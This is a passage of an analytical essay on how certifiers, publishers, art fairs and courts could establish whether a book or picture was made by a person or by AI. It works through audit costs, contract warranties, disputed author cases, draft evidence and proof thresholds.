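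A publisher sees a book before it is finished, as a mill sees the yarn and then the cloth, and a record label that pays for studio time can hear a recording in progress. Self-published authors have nobody in this role unless they hire an editor, and they probably have the most to gain from a certification mark because no publisher vouches for them.

### What an audit would cost

The remaining option is spot audits, in which a certifier picks registered books at random and asks for the drafts, notes and emails behind them. Suppose a reviewer needs six hours at $50 an hour to review these and interview the author, and that a detector scan and administration bring the total to $400. These figures are guesses, but an audit is unlikely to cost as little as $10. Suppose also that an audit exposes half of the liars it examines, because some will have plausible drafts, and that exposure costs an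 author $5,000 in refunds and lost contracts.

| Share of titles audited | Cost per registered title | Chance of exposing a liar | Lying pays if the mark is worth more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $8 | 1% | $50 |
| 10% | $40 | 5% | $250 |
| 50% | $200 | 25% | $1,250 |
| 100% | $400 | 50% | $2,500 |

The first row is roughly what the Guild's $10 fee could support if everything left after the identity check went to audits. That would be enough for now if the mark really adds almost nothing to sales. An author who hires a cover designer would hardly notice a $50 fee, which could pay for the second row.

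Authors may not be able to recover the cost of auditing every book. Organic farmers pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars for certification and recover it because shoppers pay more for organic food, but readers may not pay more for human prose. The experiment with the unfinished Jason Brown story found a gap of about 1%. A premium of that size would add 15 cents to the price of a $15 book, so an author who received all of it would have to sell nearly 2,700 copies to cover a $400 audit.

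Certifiers could spend less by auditing people instead of works. A novelist with ten books would pay much less for two or three audits at random times in her career than for ten, and she could lose the mark on all ten books if one audit exposed a lie. Certifiers could also focus on authors near the yearly limit and on books that a detector flags. An honest author whose book is wrongly flagged would have to spend an afternoon finding old drafts, but that is much better than losing the mark.

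Another commenter on Friedman's article warned that authors can fake revisions as easily as final text. He sells software that records the writing process, so he has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right about files that only the author holds. An auditor would do better to rely on copies that someone else, such as an editor, agent or writing group, received at the time.

Audits look more affordable for pictures. An art fair organiser could check the layered files for three of an illustrator's forty prints. At fifteen minutes per print and £40 an hour, this would cost £30, less than the price of one print. A music distributor could similarly check the recording sessions for a few songs from each catalogue. Either certifier could issue one mark to makers who have signed a declaration and another to those who have also passed an audit, so that buyers could tell which makers had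 been audited.

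## Proving a breach without evidence in the work

Book publishers, like the Authors Guild, rely on authors' warranties without checking them. In a book contract, the author warrants that the work is original and that the rights to it are theirs to sell. The author usually also promises to cover the publisher's losses if the warranty is false (an indemnity). The publisher then prints the book and looks for evidence only if somebody complains.

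Outside evidence works fairly well for proving plagiarism, because a copied passage has an original whose author has a reason to complain, whereas a chatbot's text has neither. In autumn 2026, the Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien was accused of both plagiarism and using AI. He admitted plagiarism in his early writing after journalists found near-identical paragraphs in other people's books and news reports, according to MTL Blog's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026). It is still unknown how much of his novel came from AI, even though his publisher had outsiders examine his files.

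### What an author promises

A publisher that wants to act against an author for using AI first has to show that the contract prohibited it. Publishers Weekly reports that Penguin Random House requires "original" work, and that it trains its editors to discuss AI with authors because the word is so ambiguous. A chapter written by a chatbot may not copy anyone's work, so an author could sincerely call it original. The newspaper To Vima reports that an executive at one of the five largest American publishers said the company had decided against adding specific AI wording because the field is changing so fast.

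The author's promise about rights may be more useful. American copyright covers only what a person created, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that rule, as SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) notes. If a chatbot wrote half a novel, rivals may be free to copy that half, and the author has sold an exclusive right that doesn't exist. AI use can therefore breach a contract that never mentions AI, but the publisher still has to prove which parts the chatbot wrote.

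Some literary agencies are more explicit. Andrew Nurnberg Associates, for example, forbids its clients to use AI beyond background research. This settles most arguments about what the author promised, but it is harder to establish whether the author broke the rule.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette published it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for April 2026. Readers had been raising concerns about the prose for months. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram, tested the book and estimated that AI had generated 78% of the text. The New York Times also ran several detectors and took its evidence to Hachette. Hachette cancelled the American edition within days, and it also discontinued the British one.

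Ballard denies using AI. She says an acquaintance who edited the self-published version used it without her knowledge, and that she is pursuing legal action.

The 78% figure is an estimate of how much of the text AI produced, not the probability that Ballard used AI. By her own account, AI was used on the manuscript, so the dispute is mainly about who used it and whether she knew, which no detector can establish. Hachette may not have needed to establish either, because a warranty normally covers the book whatever the author believed about it. An editor's secret use of AI could therefore breach the warranty just as the author's own use could.

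Nobody has publicly proved Ballard's explanation true or false, and she suffered most of the consequences of that doubt. Thad McIllroy, a publishing consultant, complained that Hachette had cancelled her without giving her a chance to defend herself. If she emailed the manuscript to her editor, the attachment may still exist in both their mailboxes, with a date that neither of them controls. Comparing it with the published text would test her explanation by showing whether the suspicious passages were added during the edit.

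### Jerry Falade's lost deal

At the end of July 2026, Jerry Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, which he had sold to Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan. An editor had raised questions about AI, and the agents said that parts of Falade's account changed when they went back to him. They told publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026).

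Reports of the case conflict on basic points. KWBU's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) gives no exact sum, SmarterArticles gives $2.4 million, and Plagiarism Today found figures as high as $4 million. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks AI incidents, has published two AI-generated summaries that don't match. OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* names the author as "Jerry Valade" and reports that Minotaur canceled the contract because of detector results. OECD's *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* names him as Falade and reports that his agent and publishers all withdrew. In the agents' letter, which is better evidence than either summary, they withdraw the book themselves. To Vima, which quotes an interview with him, spells the name Falade.

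The agents and Falade even disagree about whether anyone asked him about AI. The agents wrote that they had vetted the manuscript with him and trusted his assurance that he hadn't used AI to write or edit it. Falade says nobody asked. A signed declaration would have settled whether he was asked, even if nobody had checked that the declaration was true.

Falade denies that AI wrote any of the book. He says he ran an open-source model on his own computer for research, including the chemistry of disposing of a body, and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. He also alleges racial bias, saying people assume a Black writer can't have produced work that attracts so much attention.

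Nobody has shown publicly that AI wrote any part of the novel. Marc Gerald, one of the agents, said the agency hadn't run a detector because it found Falade's explanation credible. Falade says a journalist, who had no duty to him, did put the manuscript through detection software, which produced a report counting 46 em dashes. If the manuscript was 80,000 words long, that is about one em dash every 1,700 words, which is unremarkable.

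The agents' decision to withdraw the book is some evidence of a breach, because they gave up a commission that Plagiarism Today puts at $300,000 or more. But an agency that sells a manuscript with undisclosed AI text risks its reputation with every editor it deals with, so it could have had good reason to withdraw a book that was probably honest. Falade lost the sale and will probably have to return any advance.

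### Drafts and version histories

Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, asked Publishers Weekly how authors who haven't used AI will prove it. Most writers would start with their drafts. If the drafts show a novel developing over four years, with abandoned chapters and a changed ending, it is hard to argue that the book came from a few prompts.

How much a draft proves depends on who kept it. A file on the author's own computer takes its date from that computer's clock, which the author can change. An online word processor stores the version history on the company's servers, so the author can't backdate it. But the history shows only when the words were entered, and someone can retype a chatbot's chapter by hand, or have software type it over several evenings with pauses and mistakes. Copies that other people received at the time are better evidence, as they would be in an audit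 of certified books. Falade's WhatsApp messages could therefore be useful.

Very old drafts are the best evidence that a person wrote a work. Orélien says he began his novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, in 2017 and finished a first draft in 2019, when no chatbot could have written one. A 2019 copy in someone's mailbox would have come close to clearing that draft, though not later revisions. But according to Chauvin (2026), in *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, he could produce no drafts from before autumn 2025. Their absence doesn't prove a breach, because people lose laptops and delete old files.

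Orélien's Quebec publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, at first helped him gather evidence that he had written the book. In mid-October it admitted that it had no proof that he had or hadn't used AI (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026, *Utilisation de l'IA*). Days later Orélien gave up the effort (Glorieux, 2026, *Allégations d'IA*). Boréal then commissioned an outside analysis of his manuscript files, which found traces of AI tools in some files' metadata.

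Chauvin calls this formal confirmation that Orélien used AI in the novel. Boréal claimed less, saying it still didn't know how much AI had contributed and probably never would. A tag in a file might mean that software drafted a chapter or only that it corrected punctuation. Orélien admits using AI for research but maintains that it wrote none of the sentences. However, Boréal says he had assured it that he never used AI at all, and one tag is enough to contradict that. Boréal ended the relationship over this assurance, so it didn't have to establish who wrote which sentence. When a publisher asks a broad question about AI use, the answer is much easier to disprove.

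Good records don't always protect the writer. In November 2026 the agent Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens and began unwinding the deals for her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*. O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted, acknowledges that Mertens had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. Two detectors had passed the text, but a British publisher then ran it through Pangram, which flagged it. O'Keefe acted the same day. Mertens denies using AI to write the book and cites her drafts, handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

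Pangram has rarely flagged human fiction in tests, so its result needed explaining, and the eleven drafts could have helped. If someone scanned them all and the flags started at the eighth, they could ask Mertens what changed after the seventh. She admits using Grammarly for punctuation and grammar, and a user might not realise that some of its features rewrite whole sentences with a language model. If the flags started at the first draft, either AI was used from the beginning or the software wrongly flags her style, and scanning something she wrote years ago would help to tell which. O'Keefe's letter describes no such comparison.

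### When software can write the drafts

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can now do a skilled programmer's day of work. It is probably easier for them to take a finished novel and write eleven rougher drafts of it, including a subplot that the author seems to have cut later. Evidence of how a picture was made can also be faked. Paints-Undo, a free program released in 2024, turns a finished picture into a video that appears to show someone drawing it.

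Suppose an organiser thinks there is a 50% chance that an illustrator used AI, and asks for her working files. Suppose also that 90% of honest illustrators can produce such files, and that 10% of dishonest ones can fake them. If she produces them, the chance that she used AI falls to 10%. If she can't, it rises to 90%.

If agents let half the dishonest illustrators fake the files, producing them lowers the chance of a breach only to 36%, but failing to produce them still raises it to 83%. As forgery gets easier, good records do less to clear an honest person, while missing ones remain nearly as damning. Missing records stop mattering only when almost every liar can fake them, and by then having the records is worthless as evidence too.

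An organiser can slow this down by preferring evidence that a maker can't create after the accusation. An agent can write a plausible draft for last March in a few minutes, but it can't make that draft arrive in an editor's mailbox last March. Someone who plans the deception from the start can still send fake drafts as the months go by. That takes much more effort, which may deter a person selling prints but probably not someone hoping for a $2 million advance.

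### Layered files and live demonstrations

A layered image file keeps the sketch, ink and colours separate, and some drawing programs also record every stroke. An AI picture is usually a single flat image. Only the illustrator has the layered file, so an organiser must ask for it, ideally under a contract that gives them the right to. At Dragon Con, the organisers said a vendor's videos showed that she had used AI.

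A careful cheat can trace an AI-generated picture of a heron on a new layer, then delete the original. The tracing is a real drawing made by hand, and nothing in the file can show where the composition came from. Software that splits a flat picture into layers makes this quicker, although the layers may look odd to an illustrator. If asked about a particular decision, such as why the heron's left leg has three sketches, an honest artist can answer in a minute, while a liar has to improvise.

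A supervised demonstration is harder to fake, because an AI can't help anyone draw, write or play the piano in a room without devices. But it exposes only people with no skill at all.

An afternoon of writing is a poor sample of a novelist's work, since a published page may have gone through ten revisions and an editor. An interview about the book would be better. The interviewer could ask which character the author cut, or what an early reader disliked, and compare the answers with what that reader remembers. Nervous people do badly in interviews and some artists can't work quickly or in public, so a failure should lead to more questions before any penalty.

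### Witnesses and account records

Generating a picture leaves no supplier or import record to trace, so the most likely witnesses are people close to the maker, such as a spouse, studio assistant, co-author or editor. In the *Shy Girl* dispute, the acquaintance whom Ballard blames is best placed to settle the matter, but would have to admit to something embarrassing.

Witnesses can also lie, and a rival can fake a screenshot of a chatbot conversation in a minute. An organiser should therefore ask an informant for details that can be checked, such as a picture the seller hasn't shown anyone yet or the date she made a particular print. Paying for tips would produce more of them, including more false ones.

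Bank statements are harder to fake, but the bank will normally give them only to the account holder, a court or investigators with legal powers. A subscription to an image generator proves little, but an invoice for 400 generated images in the week before a fair would cast doubt on an artist's claim that she drew everything. The lack of an invoice means very little, because many tools are free.

### Courts and AI companies' logs

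A lawsuit can give an organiser or a publisher access to records they couldn't otherwise demand. In civil cases in England and the United States, each side generally has to hand over relevant documents, including ones that hurt its case. If someone deletes files once a lawsuit looks likely, the judge may infer that the files contained damaging evidence. Courts can also order outsiders, such as banks, to produce records.

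Falade has hired a lawyer, and if he or Ballard sues, their drafts and any chatbot histories also become evidence. An author who had secretly used AI would take a serious risk by suing, so filing a claim is some evidence of honesty. Threatening to sue carries almost no risk, so it is weaker evidence.

AI companies hold records of what their models produced for each user, which may be the best evidence, and courts can obtain them. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and later to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. That case concerned the company's own conduct, and privacy law may prevent a private party from getting one user's conversations from the company. But the judge can order the user to download her own history and hand it over.

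Finding the heron poem in a log wouldn't prove a breach on its own, because a poet may paste her own work into a chatbot and ask for comments. If the poem appears in the model's output before she ever typed it in, the model almost certainly wrote it. If it first appears in her message, the log shows only that she had the text by then, and she may have got it from another company's model.

A user can't easily alter a company's log, though she can use a second account or delete conversations before anyone asks for them. Someone could also plant evidence against an author by pasting her stolen manuscript into a chat and telling the model to repeat it, but that log would be in another account and dated later than her drafts.

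A log also covers only one company's models. Falade says he ran his research model on his own computer. If he did, no AI company has a log that he or anyone else could use to show whether he asked it only about chemistry or also asked it for chapters. Someone who might later have to prove how they worked therefore has a reason to use a commercial service and keep the history, even if a private model would work just as well.

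### How sure an accuser has to be

Let p be the probability that a maker lied, H the harm of punishing an honest one and L the harm of letting a liar go. Punishment causes an expected harm of (1 − p)H, and doing nothing causes pL. So punishment does less harm when

p > H / (H + L).

If punishing an innocent person is as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold for punishment is a 50% probability of guilt. This is roughly the ordinary civil court standard, that a claim is more likely true than not. If punishing an innocent person is ten times worse, the threshold is 91%, which is nearer to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, though judges avoid giving that standard a number.

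A fair or a prize jury can act on weaker evidence than a court, because nobody has a right to a stall or a prize. In September the Goncourt Academy, which awards France's best-known literary prize, removed Orélien's novel from its list of sixteen. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that the Academy judged the book "selon toute vraisemblance" (in all likelihood) largely the product of AI. RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) reports that the Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, said everything pointed the same way whichever detector was used. That could justify leaving a book off a list, but announcing the reason harmed Orélien far more than losing the place did, so the Academy needed to be surer before announcing the reason than before removing the book.

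A publisher weighing a cancellation is likely to count mostly its own losses. Suppose a publisher has agreed to an advance of $2.4 million, expects a profit of $400,000 if the book is honest, and would lose the whole advance on a book it couldn't protect. The advance comes from a real case, but the other figures are hypothetical. Cancelling is in the publisher's own interest whenever the chance of AI use is above 14%, which is 0.4 / (0.4 + 2.4). If it also counted the $2.4 million that an honest author would lose, the threshold would be 54%.

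A publisher has an interest in defending a book that already sells well. Simon & Schuster had bought the rights to *Daggermouth*, a self-published romance that tops bestseller lists. When The Atlantic reported signs of AI use in it, the publisher stood by the author, who denies the claim, and said it wouldn't draw conclusions from tools known to produce false positives. Tuhin Chakrabarty, whose study included a Pangram test of the book, suspects that its sales influenced the publisher's response. He may be right, even if the publisher's objection to the evidence is also valid.

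If an author sues over a cancelled contract, the publisher generally has to prove the breach it relied on. Even a contract that leaves the decision to one side's opinion doesn't let that side reach any conclusion it likes. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow of a ship's engineer who had disappeared at sea. The employer had refused her a death payment after concluding that he killed himself, and the court found that the employer's evidence was too weak for so serious a finding. Judges expect particular care from employers, so a publisher might get more leeway, but relying on a detector score alone would be risky.

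When an author sues an accuser for libel, the burden of proof depends on the country. In England, the accuser has to prove that the accusation is true. In the United States, an author suing a newspaper over a matter of public concern generally has to prove that it is false, which means proving how she wrote her book.

Criminal investigators have the strongest powers, since they can seize a laptop and get a warrant for a company's records, but they also have to prove the most. A prosecutor would probably need a log, an admission or a witness as well as a detector score, and few prosecutors would gather that evidence to pursue a stallholder.

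### Who should carry the doubt

A rule-maker could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring creators to prove that a person did the work. Suppose 1,000 sellers at a marketplace declare that they drew their own pictures, and 100 of them are lying. As before, 90% of honest sellers have good records and 10% of liars can fake them. Suppose also that a year's notice raises the share of honest sellers with records to 98%, and that complaints and detectors together flag 50 liars and 9 honest sellers.

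| Rule | Liars punished | Honest sellers punished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every seller must produce records, without notice | 90 | 90 |
| Every seller must produce records, after a year's notice | 90 | 18 |
| The same, once half of liars can fake records | 50 | 18 |
| Only suspected sellers must produce records, after notice | 45 | Probably none |
| The same, once half of liars can fake records | 25 | Probably none |

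If people had no advance notice of the rule, half of those punished would be honest. Notice helps a great deal and takes only a sentence in the contract, so it is hard to defend applying the rule to work people made before they knew about it. Inspecting only suspected sellers halves the number of liars punished but spares nearly all the honest sellers. This result depends on the suspicion being reasonably accurate. If sellers were suspected at random, the only benefit would be fewer inspections.

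Prejudice can also influence who comes under suspicion. Falade alleges racial bias, Orélien has complained of a racist plot, and Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes the dispute over whether the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir wrote the story that won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Three cases can't establish a pattern without a count of the other writers who came under suspicion. But a jury can largely avoid the problem in its initial screening by running the same check on every book on its list, instead of only on those that someone found suspiciously good.

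Some honest people are also more likely than others to lack records. Someone who paints in watercolour, writes on a borrowed computer or throws away bad drafts has less to show than someone with a paid cloud account. Drafts can also contain private material, such as notes about relatives or a source's real name, and an honest writer might prefer losing a deal to handing them over. The harm extends beyond individual disputes. Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, warns about a climate of distrust, and the novelist Lincoln Michel expects publishers to rely more on writers they already know, which would hurt beginners.

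Punishing people who admit to using AI makes the problem worse, because it gives others a good reason to keep quiet. The literary agent Emma Dries turned down a non-fiction writer whose work she liked after the writer admitted using AI often, though the writer said it was only for inspiration. Dries expects the writer to find another agent, since others had already made offers, and doubts the subject will come up again, since some agents avoid asking.

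A contract could divide the risk more fairly than these cases did. It could name the permitted uses of AI and require the author to email the editor a draft every few months, so that both sides have dated copies. If a specific doubt arose, the author would have a month to respond to an examiner chosen by both sides, and neither side would discuss it publicly until the examiner finished. If the author had no records but there was no other evidence against them, they might have to accept a smaller payment on publication or a label saying that nobody has verified how they wrote the book. The publisher could cancel only after showing that the author's statement was probably false.
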